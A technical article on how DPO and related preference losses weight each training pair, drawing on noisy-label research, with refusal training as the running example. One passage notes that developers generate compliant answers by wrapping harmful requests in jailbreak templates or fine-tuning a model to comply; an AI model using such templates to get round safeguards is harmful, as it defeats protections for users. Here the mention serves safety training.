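# Gradient weighting in preference losses and its effect on learning to refuse

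## Preference losses, refusal training and the gradient of DPO

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, with a label marking the better one, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards that response. Developers apply it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They use it to improve writing and instruction-following, and also to teach the model to refuse requests for, say, a working computer virus.

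*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the method on which most later work builds. Its loss, the number that training is meant to lower, determines which way each preference pair moves the model and how strongly. Nobody sets that strength by hand; it follows from the formula and changes as training goes on.

A low loss does not guarantee that a model will refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a 2026 report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three attempts to teach refusal with DPO. The first used pairs from the harmful part of an existing text collection, the second used pairs generated by the model itself, and the third used pairs made by third parties. None reversed the model's compliance with harmful requests. The report concludes that DPO's training metrics can look perfect while the model's behaviour stays the same, at least when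 the dataset is small and the model has a strong tendency to comply.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt x and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

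Here π stands for the model. The product of hundreds of token probabilities is tiny, so researchers use its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The logarithm is measured in nats, and a response that gains one nat becomes about 2.7 times as probable.

The log-probability of a response depends heavily on its length. If every token has probability 0.8, a 20-token refusal has a log-probability of about −4.5 nats and a 200-token answer has about −45. The refusal's log-probability is about 40 nats higher only because the refusal is shorter. Gaps of tens of nats between two responses are therefore common, and they do not by themselves mean that a model is inclined to refuse.

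### Building refusal pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. For refusal training, the natural pair has a harmful request as the prompt, a refusal as the chosen response and a compliant answer as the rejected one. This is a *decisive refusal pair* because the two responses differ in the behavior the developer wants to teach.

The compliant answer in a pair can be harder to obtain than the refusal, since a model with some safety training will often decline to write it. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of their model on a small set of harmful prompts with harmful answers until the copy complied, had it answer many more, and checked the resulting pairs by hand. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes two other methods, which are either to wrap the request in a jailbreak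 template (a wording known to get round safeguards) or to prompt a model directly and keep the outputs that a safety classifier flags. To discourage over-refusal, its developers also made pairs for harmless requests, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a needless refusal as the rejected one. They used the pairs to train reward models, which score responses, but DPO takes data of the same form.

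The source of the refusals also matters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares human-written refusals with ones that a fine-tuned 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Bilibili produced when a system prompt told it to refuse. In response to a question about how to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal apologises and invites another question. The self-generated one declines, explains the harm a virus does and suggests ways to protect a computer. The team adopted the self-generated refusals. The human-written ones had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned low probabilities to their tokens, and training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities.

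Many safety datasets contain a good number of preference pairs whose labels carry no information about whether to refuse. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should decline, and sampled two responses to each from the model they meant to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses got the same label, a general-purpose reward model broke the tie. The starting models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most of these prompts, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. In such a *both-refusal pair*, the label records only which refusal the reward model scored higher.

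Developers can make such pairs rarer by choosing responses that differ widely. The developers of a family of Japanese models had a judge score several candidate responses for safety from 1 to 5, then paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). They also discarded pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other, because they worried that the model would learn about length. A wide gap in scores makes a decisive pair more likely, though a judge may also score one refusal well above another.

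### The DPO loss

Before DPO, developers usually trained a language model on comparisons in two stages. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's responses, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

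Rafailov and colleagues exploited the fact that this problem has an exact solution. For a reward r, the best model is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

π_ref is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

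Read in this direction, the formula gives every language model an implied reward. The implied reward of a response is β times the difference, in nats, between its log-probability under the model and under the reference, up to a constant for each prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects rewards with labels. It sets the probability that people prefer one response to another at σ(difference in reward), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the difference. This makes the method practical, because computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response.

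Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. Four quantities then describe a pair:

- the *policy margin*, m = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x), under the model in training;
- the reference margin, m_ref, which is the same difference under the reference model;
- the *relative margin*, u = β(m − m_ref);
- the *comparison probability*, p = σ(u), which is the probability that DPO's implied preference model gives to the label being right.

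The DPO loss for the pair is −log p, the usual loss for a binary classifier that predicts whether the label is right. Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs.

β began as the strength of the penalty for straying. In the loss it sets how many nats of progress count as a lot. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarisation task, and Li and colleagues also used 0.1.

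### The gradient, step by step

Training moves the model's parameters θ a small step against the gradient of the loss, so the gradient for a preference pair shows how that pair changes the model. Deriving it takes two steps and uses the chain rule.

The sigmoid has slope σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), so the derivative of the loss −log σ(u) with respect to u is −(1 − σ(u)), or −(1 − p).

Next comes how u changes as the parameters change. The reference model is frozen, so m_ref is a constant and drops out, leaving

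∇u = β [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)].

Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the DPO loss on one pair:

∇L = −β (1 − p) [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)].

The term in brackets is the *direction*. A gradient descent step moves the parameters to raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The factor 1 − p is the *pair weight*, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's gradient. β scales the gradient of every pair equally.

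In a decisive refusal pair with β = 0.1, the reference model might give the refusal −60 nats and the compliant answer −70, so that m_ref is 10. At the first step of training, the model and the reference are identical, so u is 0 and the weight is one half. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that this holds for every pair in the dataset, whichever response the model favours. Suppose that later in training the refusal is at −58 and the compliant answer at −83. The policy margin is now 25, which is 15 nats above the reference, so u = 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, p is 0.82 and the pair weight has dropped to 0.18. If the margin had moved 15 nats the other way, the weight would have risen to 0.82. At 45 nats above the reference, the weight would be about 0.01, and the pair, now called a *satisfied pair*, would have almost no effect on what the model learns next.

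With β = 1 the same 15 nats would have cut the weight to less than one in a million.

The derivation also shows that the reference model enters the gradient only through p. It affects how quickly each pair's weight fades, but not the direction of that pair's gradient. Rafailov and colleagues considered the weight important because a simpler loss, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down without this fading, reduced a summarising model to repeating single words. That result is good evidence that some limit on the updates is necessary, but no evidence that DPO's limit, which relies on comparison to a reference, is the right one for refusals.

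### What the loss leaves free

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. In the worked pair, the refusal rose by 2 nats and the compliant answer fell by 13. If the refusal had instead fallen from −60 to −75 and the compliant answer from −70 to −100, the policy margin would still be 25, and the loss and the pair weight would be the same. But the refusal would have become about three million times less probable.

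Probabilities sum to one, so any probability these two responses lose in total goes to other responses, which may be harmful. For example, a model might have only three possible replies to a harmful request: a polite refusal with probability 0.50, a curt refusal with 0.30, and compliance with 0.20. Training on a pair that ranks the polite refusal above the curt one could move these probabilities to 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78. The polite refusal would go from 1.7 times as probable as the curt one to ten times as probable, so the loss would fall even though the model would now comply 78% of the time.

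Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace this freedom to the whole family of losses built on a margin between two responses. Developers want the margin to grow because the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, but it can also grow while both probabilities fall or both rise. When the rejected response is a compliant answer, a rise in both is a safety problem. Razin and colleagues use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the chosen response's probability while the loss improves.

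### The reference, and three views of what to change

DPO measures progress by u, which is relative to the reference, but a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. A pair can therefore show a large gain in u while the refusal remains less probable than the compliant answer. If the reference puts the compliant answer 20 nats ahead and training narrows the gap to 5, the pair has gained 15 nats. Its weight is then 0.18, as in the worked example, although the compliant answer is still about 150 times as probable as the refusal.

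Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, kept the two measures apart. They asked how often preference-trained models give the chosen response the higher probability outright, and found that the models mostly managed this for fewer than 60% of pairs in common preference datasets. This may be part of what happened to the Portuguese model. The accuracy that developers usually log during DPO training counts the pairs with u above zero, and it can reach 100% without a single refusal overtaking its compliant rival. (With a small dataset, a plain failure to generalise would look much the same.)

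The reference is still useful because it penalises long responses just as the trained model does, so subtracting its margin removes much of the advantage a short refusal gets from its length. Neither m nor u is a refusal rate, because that depends on all the ways a model might decline or comply, and a pair contains at most one refusal and one compliant response.

Researchers disagree about how to weight pairs. Some would give less weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. DPO gives the most weight to pairs with the lowest p, and its loss does not distinguish a pair with a flipped label from one the model has yet to learn. *ROPO* (2024) proposes a loss that suppresses the gradients of uncertain pairs to keep the model from fitting wrong labels. *FocalPO* (2025) reduces the weight of wrongly ranked pairs and reports better scores than DPO on tests of general helpfulness.

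Others want training to keep making refusals more likely. Zhao and colleagues object that DPO nearly stops raising the probability of a refusal once it has gained somewhat more than that of the harmful answer, although safety calls for a model that refuses consistently. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "premature satisfaction" for cases like the one above, where the weight fades while the model still favours the wrong response. When the model gets a decisive refusal pair badly wrong, the advice to keep raising refusals can conflict with the advice to put less weight on wrongly ranked pairs.

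A third proposal is to control the two responses separately. DPO multiplies the pushes on the chosen and rejected responses by the same number, β(1 − p), so changing a pair's weight strengthens or weakens both pushes without changing the balance between them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, rescale the two pushes separately during training, aiming to make the rejected response less likely without also making the chosen one less likely.

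## What research on noisy labels found about loss functions

Researchers who train image classifiers have long had to decide whether an example the model gets wrong should count for more or less. People and automatic tools mislabel pictures, and a large neural network can memorise the mistakes. Their work on *label noise* applies to DPO because the DPO loss is the standard classification loss with two classes.

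In most of the experiments, researchers take a dataset with reliable labels, such as CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 or 100 classes), change a known share of the training labels, and measure accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The noise is *symmetric* if a changed label is equally likely to become any other class, and *asymmetric* if it tends to become a similar class, as when a truck is labelled as a car.

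### How a loss weights examples

A classifier gives each class j a score z_j, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C)],

where C is the number of classes. Let p, without a subscript, be the probability of the labelled class, whether or not the label is correct.

*Cross entropy*, the usual loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labeled class. *Absolute error* is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which equals 2(1 − p). *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) proposed a compromise, (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. It approaches cross entropy as q goes to 0 and is half the absolute error at q = 1.

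To see how hard each loss pushes on an example, differentiate it with respect to the labelled class's logit. By the chain rule, this is the slope of the loss in p times the slope of p in the logit, and the second slope is always p(1 − p):

- cross entropy: −1/p × p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)
- absolute error: −1 × p(1 − p) = −p(1 − p)
- generalized cross entropy: −p^(q−1) × p(1 − p) = −p^q(1 − p)

The minus sign means a training step raises the labelled logit. The step lowers the other logits by the same total amount, divided among them in proportion to their probabilities. This division is the same for all three losses, so they differ only in the weight.

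| Probability of the labelled class | Cross entropy | Generalized cross entropy, q = 0.7 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The losses give nearly the same weight to examples the model has already learned. In the table, cross entropy gives up to a hundred times the weight that absolute error does to examples whose labels the model considers improbable. Once a classifier has learned something, it assigns low probability to most wrong labels, and also to correct labels on difficult images.

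### Symmetric losses

The theoretical case for absolute error does not mention weights at all. Aritra Ghosh and colleagues proved in 2017 that certain losses tolerate symmetric noise, and Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose that, with probability r, a random draw from all C classes replaces the true label. The expected loss on the noisy data is then

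(1 − r) × (expected loss on clean data) + (r/C) × (expected sum of the loss over all C possible labels).

A loss is *symmetric* if that sum is the same constant whatever the model predicts. The second term then doesn't affect which model is best, so the best model for the noisy data is also the best for the clean data. Absolute error is symmetric because the sum of 1 − p_k over all C classes is always C − 1. The sum for cross entropy grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, so the random labels make the model's predictions less confident.

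The guarantee holds as long as r is below 1, which allows almost 90% wrong labels with ten classes and almost 50% with two. For asymmetric noise, the proof also needs a model with zero loss on the clean data. Hu and Ma (2026) explain in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* that a broader family, the asymmetric losses, meets a weaker condition and still tolerates noise when correct labels dominate.

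The theorem is about an average over unlimited data. A real training set usually has one label per image, so a network can bring the absolute error on that set to zero by memorising every label, including the wrong ones. The theorem also doesn't cover whether or how training reaches the best model.

### Does absolute error treat examples equally?

Zhang and Sabuncu explained the behaviour of the two losses through their gradients. The gradient is −(1/p)∇p for cross entropy and −∇p for absolute error, where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label. The factor 1/p gives more weight to examples whose labels the model gives low probability. They concluded that absolute error, which lacks this factor, "treats every sample equally", which makes it robust to noisy labels but slow to train. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, absolute error reached at most 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000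 passes through the data, while cross entropy reached 39.92% after seven.

In *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) differentiated with respect to the logits instead and reached a different conclusion. Absolute error's weight, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, so the loss gives the most weight to examples the model is uncertain about.

Both derivatives are correct, and the dispute is over which factor to call the weight. The logit view describes the update better because ∇p contains the factor p(1 − p), which comes from the softmax and varies between examples. The softmax has no parameters of its own, so every update to the network passes through the logits and includes this factor. Under absolute error, an example at p = 0.5 and another at p = 0.01 have the same derivative with respect to p, but the first has a derivative about 25 times as large with respect to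 the logits. Neither view accounts for the fact that some examples' logits respond more strongly to a change in the parameters. For a given model, though, each example's response is the same under every loss, so it does not affect the comparison.

Wang and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. With cross entropy, the network learned to reproduce 96.2% of the correct labels and 75.0% of the wrong ones. With absolute error, it learned 74.3% and 8.1% respectively. Test accuracy was similar, at 63.3% for cross entropy and 66.9% for absolute error, because the network memorised wrong labels with cross entropy and missed about a quarter of the correct ones with absolute error.

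The low figure of 8.1% might therefore reflect generally poor learning more than resistance to wrong labels. But a third loss in the same experiment shows that a weight that peaks at p = 0.5 can keep a network from fitting most wrong labels while still letting it fit most correct ones. The weight of this loss, exp(8p(1 − p)), rises from 1 at the extremes to about 7.4 in the middle. With it, the network fitted 93.1% of the correct labels and only 6.5% of the wrong ones, and test accuracy rose to 81.5%.

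*Active Negative Loss* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) still uses the older description, that absolute error treats all samples equally, and supports it with the gradient of the loss with respect to the output probabilities.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues study a loss that does weight examples equally at the logits. This *unhinged loss* is the average of all the logits, minus the labelled logit. It is linear in the logits, so its gradient with respect to them is the same whatever the model predicts. Earlier papers, including Zhang and Sabuncu's, had treated it as equivalent to absolute error. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that the two differ, and that the unhinged loss is essentially the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike.

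This matters because it reveals a second route to robustness. Absolute error reduces the push from examples the model gets wrong. The unhinged loss keeps up the push from examples it already gets right, an idea close to the proposal that training should go on raising refusals. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, the unhinged loss reached 59.9% test accuracy, against 47.8% for cross entropy and 7.3% for absolute error. A blend of the unhinged loss and absolute error reached 65.9%. (The unhinged loss has no lower bound, so in these runs the logits were first scaled to a fixed length, and the weights at the network's raw outputs were no longer exactly equal.)

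### Why robust losses underfit

Wrong labels cannot explain a result as low as absolute error's 7.3%. In *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, Ou and Zhang (2023) trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels and got 9.85% test accuracy with absolute error and 71.02% with cross entropy. Accuracy on the training images was 10.32% with absolute error and 99.97% with cross entropy, so the network trained with absolute error had failed to learn even its training examples. On CIFAR-10, the two losses were about a percentage point apart.

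Wang and colleagues had blamed the small variance of absolute error's weights, which leaves informative examples with too little influence over the rest. Ou and Zhang object that an explanation based on telling clean examples from noisy ones cannot cover a failure on clean data. Their own starts from a margin between the labelled class and all the others together:

Δ = z_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j).

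Here y is the labelled class, and p is the sigmoid of the margin Δ. For any loss that depends only on p, the logit gradient is a weight times the gradient of Δ. The gradient of Δ sets the direction, and the absolute values of its entries always sum to 2, so the weight alone determines the size of the logit gradient. DPO's gradient has the same form, with the difference between two responses' log-probabilities as the margin.

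Ou and Zhang found two ways for the weight to cause underfitting. One is that the weight can be tiny from the start. An untrained network spreads its probability over all classes, so p is small when there are many classes. They approximate the average starting margin as −2.6 with 10 classes and −5.1 with 100, which corresponds to p of about 0.07 and 0.006. Absolute error's weight is then about 0.06 with 10 classes and 0.006 with 100, while cross entropy's is above 0.9 in both cases. With 100 classes, the examples' margins barely change before the learning rate, which normally shrinks during training, becomes very small.

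The weight can also start large and shrink too fast as the margin grows, as it does with *normalized cross entropy*. This loss divides the cross entropy for the given label by the sum of the cross entropies for all possible labels, which makes it symmetric. It reached only 29.67% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100. Adding absolute error, whose updates peak at a larger margin, raised this to 68.28%.

Two interventions support the first cause. Ou and Zhang rescaled absolute error's weight curve so that examples fell in its higher part at the start of training, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 rose from 3.69% to 70.97% in that set of runs. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, reached the same diagnosis but instead added a constant to the labelled class's logit during training. With a constant of 3, absolute error's accuracy on clean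 CIFAR-100 rose from 6.84% to 76.49%, slightly above cross entropy's.

With 40% symmetric noise, however, the same constant gave 44.20% accuracy, below cross entropy's 46.46%. A constant of 1.5 gave 55.71% at that noise level and 74.81% on clean data. Putting more weight on improbable labels helps the network start learning, but it also leads the network to learn more of the wrong labels.

Generalized cross entropy has the same weakness in a milder form, because its extra factor p^q shrinks as classes are added. With the 2,731 signs of an American Sign Language dataset, p^q is about 0.45 at the start of training for q = 0.1, but 0.04 for q = 0.4 and 0.004 for q = 0.7. Shitara and Ochiai (2026), in *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, found that the best q varied with the noise rate and the model. At 20% noise, q = 0.4 raised one model from 36.2% to 46.2%. On another model,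 it did worse than cross entropy on validation data, and they had to go back to 0.1. A DPO pair has only two outcomes and starts at p = 0.5, so its weight would not start out tiny under any of these losses, though it could still vanish too soon.

In the same study, Shitara and Ochiai also tested robust losses on a second task, recognising continuous signing. Replacing cross entropy with these losses in one part of the training objective lowered word error rates by 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points. But the robust losses also had much smaller gradients overall, and when the researchers matched the size of the initial gradients, the advantage shrank to between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Much of the apparent benefit of a loss's shape can therefore come from smaller updates overall, which a lower learning rate or a smaller coefficient would also produce.

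### The training schedule can reverse the result

Giving improbable labels a low weight protects a model only if the wrong labels are the improbable ones, which they usually are early in training. Correctly labelled images of a class push the network in similar directions, so it learns them sooner, and what it learns from them can make the wrong labels less probable. Absolute error increases this difference by giving even less weight to the examples learned more slowly. Ou and Zhang measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. Under absolute error, the average weight of a correctly labelled example was more than three times that of a mislabelled one. Under cross entropy, it was 0.39 to 0.77 times that of a mislabelled one.

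This lead is temporary because well-learned examples have little weight under all three losses in the table, so the wrong labels eventually account for most of the remaining weight. With a constant learning rate and long training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, absolute error ended up fitting the wrong labels much as cross entropy did. Cross entropy also appeared robust when Ou and Zhang only raised or lowered the learning rate. MNIST is an easy dataset, but Hu and Ma later showed a similar pattern on the harder CIFAR-100, where generalized cross entropy gained accuracy quickly and then levelled off or declined under several kinds of noise.

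Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared a schedule that lowers the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve with one that holds it constant until a single drop near the end. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, generalized cross entropy scored 21.5% with the cosine schedule and 38.5% with the other. With 40% asymmetric noise, the unhinged loss scored 42.6% with the cosine schedule and 64.8% with the other. These gaps are as large as many of the differences between losses that papers in this field report, so a ranking obtained under one schedule may not hold under another.

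### When an improbable label is a wrong label

Some losses go further and ignore improbable examples. Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed a truncated version of their loss, whose gradient is zero whenever p is below a threshold, which they set at 0.5. Because nearly every example is below the threshold early in training, they alternated between training the network and choosing again which examples to keep. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) introduces two losses whose gradient becomes zero or changes sign for examples that are probably mislabelled. Where the sign changes, training moves the model away from the given label.

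All such methods depend on how good the model is when it judges a label improbable. The early experiments trained networks from scratch, whereas a pretrained model often begins with a fair idea of the right answer. *NLPrompt* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, by training only a short prompt. On Flowers102, which has about as many classes as CIFAR-100, accuracy with absolute error fell from 88.47% with 10% wrong labels to 80.87% with 70%, while accuracy with cross entropy fell from 92.71% to 57.61%. Pan and colleagues explain the result with a theory of how networks learn features. A simpler explanation, based on the weights, may be that examples in a pretrained model need not start at the low end of the curve.

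Language models provide the clearest test, because each token is a choice among many thousands of classes. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on example answers with the same family of losses, giving each token the weight p^α(1 − p), where α corresponds to q. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics already gave the mathematics training tokens an average probability of 0.81. Absolute error raised its average score on five benchmarks to 36.5%, compared with 22.7% for cross entropy. Ignoring every token with p below 0.2 gave a similar score of 38.2%.

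The ranking reversed on puzzles made of lettering drawn in keyboard characters. Pretraining had barely prepared the models for these puzzles, and the average probability was about 0.01. A general 7-billion-parameter model solved 35.2% of them after training with cross entropy and none after training with absolute error. The puzzle answers were correct, and the model assigned them low probability only because it had not yet learned the task. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, neither loss had a consistent advantage.

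## How much weight DPO and similar losses give each pair

DPO is cross entropy with two classes, using the implied rewards of the two responses as logits. It weights each pair by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the preferred response wins. Cross entropy weights a labelled image the same way, with p as the probability of the correct class, so other classification losses should also carry over to preference pairs.

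Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, built a whole family of preference losses on this idea. They took losses f that statisticians already used for two-class problems and applied each one to u. The logistic loss, which is cross entropy with two classes, gives DPO. The squared loss gives IPO and the hinge loss gives the main part of SLiC, two methods that researchers had already derived in other ways. For any such loss, the chain rule gives

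∇f(u) = −β w(u) [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)], where w(u) = −f′(u).

The bracketed term is the direction from DPO's gradient. It is the same for every f, and only the weight w(u) depends on f. With a positive weight, a training step widens the policy margin. A pair with zero weight has no effect, and a negative weight reverses the step, making the rejected response more probable relative to the chosen one.

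### Six weight curves

With two classes, the *sigmoid loss*, 1 − p, is half the absolute error, and its weight is p(1 − p). In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a preference-training library, "sigmoid" instead means the ordinary DPO loss.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO, which fits the margin to a target. On the scale of u, its loss is (u − ½)², up to a constant factor, and its weight is 1 − 2u. The target of u = ½ lies 1/(2β) nats above the reference margin, or 5 nats when β is 0.1. (Tang and colleagues write the loss as (u − 1)², which doubles the target.)

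The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − u), so its weight is 1 until u reaches 1 and 0 from then on. This loss adapts SLiC by measuring the margin relative to the reference model. The original SLiC loss, whose gradient appears in *3D-Properties* (2024), uses the policy's margin alone and adds a term that keeps raising the chosen response's probability after the hinge reaches zero.

The last two losses assume that errors have reversed a known share ε of the pairs. *Label-smoothed DPO* averages the DPO losses for the two possible orders, and *noise-corrected DPO* subtracts the loss for the reverse order:

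- label-smoothed: −(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u)
- noise-corrected: [−(1 − ε) log σ(u) + ε log σ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε)

The slope of −log σ(−u) is p. The first weight is therefore (1 − ε)(1 − p) − εp = 1 − p − ε, and the second is [(1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp] / (1 − 2ε).

| Loss | Weight w(u) | u = −3 | u = 0 | u = 3 | Weight reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | never |
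| Sigmoid loss | p(1 − p) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | never |
| IPO | 1 − 2u | 7 | 1 | −5 | at u = 0.5 |
| Hinge loss | 1 if u < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | at u = 1 |
| Label-smoothed DPO, ε = 0.1 | 1 − p − ε | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 | at u = 2.2 |
| Noise-corrected DPO, ε = 0.1 | [(1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp] / (1 − 2ε) | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.17 | never |

The numbers are original calculations from the formulas. With β = 0.1, u = 3 means the policy margin is 30 nats above the reference margin, and u = −3 means 30 nats below. The overall size of the weights in a row matters little, since a different learning rate would rescale them all. The useful comparison is between the weight at u = 0 and the weights on either side of it in the same row.

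### Misranked, undecided and satisfied pairs

A pair at u = −3 is one that the model ranks much worse than the reference did. DPO gives it almost twice the weight of an undecided pair. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, see a danger in this for mislabelled pairs, because a model that has learned well from the rest of the data should do badly on a wrong label, and DPO then applies its strongest updates to that label. IPO goes further, with seven times the weight of an undecided pair at u = −3 and 21 times at u = −10. The hinge loss treats misranked and undecided pairs alike. Among the six, only the sigmoid loss gives misranked pairs less weight than undecided ones, by a factor of more than five. (*ROPO* and FocalPO also reduce the weight of badly misranked pairs.)

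Few losses give a misranked pair less weight than an undecided one, because most standard losses are convex. The slope of a convex loss never decreases as u grows. The weight is minus the slope, so it never increases as u grows, and a misranked pair gets at least as much weight as an undecided one. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss, (1 − p)², among their convex examples, but it is not convex, because its weight, 2p(1 − p)², peaks at p = 1/3 and falls towards zero on both sides.

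All six losses give undecided pairs a positive weight, so training with any of them begins by widening the margin. They differ in how quickly that weight falls as u increases. Near u = 0, DPO's weight is about ½ − u/4, so it falls by half its starting value per unit of u. IPO's weight falls by twice its starting value per unit, and the sigmoid loss's weight is flat. Tang and colleagues use this relative rate of decline to measure how strongly a loss keeps the model near the reference, and conclude that DPO needs a larger β than IPO to keep it equally close.

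The losses weight satisfied pairs differently. DPO's weight shrinks roughly as e^(−u) but never reaches zero. If nothing else changes, each further unit of u takes about 2.7 times as many training steps as the one before. The sigmoid loss's weight shrinks almost identically. The hinge loss's weight drops to zero, while the weights for IPO and label-smoothed DPO become negative and reduce the margin. Noise-corrected DPO keeps a minimum weight, which is 0.125 when ε is 0.1, so its margins can keep growing at a steady rate.

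Azar and colleagues designed IPO's target because DPO has no finite optimum for a pair whose label is always the same. For such a pair, DPO's loss is lowest when the rejected response has probability zero, whatever β is. Small datasets produce these pairs by chance. If 80% of people prefer one answer, a dataset that compares the two answers only once will still show a 100% preference for one of them. Azar and colleagues also trained both methods for 18,000 steps on a toy problem with three possible responses. DPO put all the probability on the overall winner at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as β rose.

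That objection is sound when the pair compares two summaries. But when refusal is clearly the better response, the developer may want the compliant answer to have a near-zero probability, and a loss whose gradient reverses after 5 nats is harder to justify.

When Tang and colleagues trained summarising models, a well-chosen β mattered more than the choice of curve. They compared six losses, including those of DPO and IPO, the hinge loss and the Savage loss. They trained with each for 20,000 steps at many values of β and scored the models with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. With every loss, quality rose as the model moved away from the reference, peaked at about the same level, and then fell. The best β was about 1 for IPO's squared loss and a truncated version of it, and about 10 for most of the others. The experiment did not involve refusals or deliberately flipped labels, where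 the left side of the curve would probably matter most.

### Two corrections for flipped labels

Label smoothing and noise correction both assume that each preference label is flipped with probability ε, but they shift DPO's weight in opposite directions. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the noise-corrected loss and proves that its weight is always DPO's weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε). Label smoothing instead subtracts ε from DPO's weight. Both methods shift DPO's whole curve without changing its shape, so misranked pairs still get the most weight.

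Chowdhury and colleagues' remedy for wrong labels gives extra weight to every pair, including, as they acknowledge, the flipped ones. Their loss therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, but it also pushes harder in the right direction on correct pairs, which are the majority.

The average effect is easy to calculate. Take many similar pairs whose correct order has relative margin u, and suppose that a share ε of them carry the wrong label. The correct ones push with weight w(u). For the flipped ones the margin has the opposite sign, so they push the other way with weight w(−u). The net push towards the correct order is

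(1 − ε) w(u) − ε w(−u).

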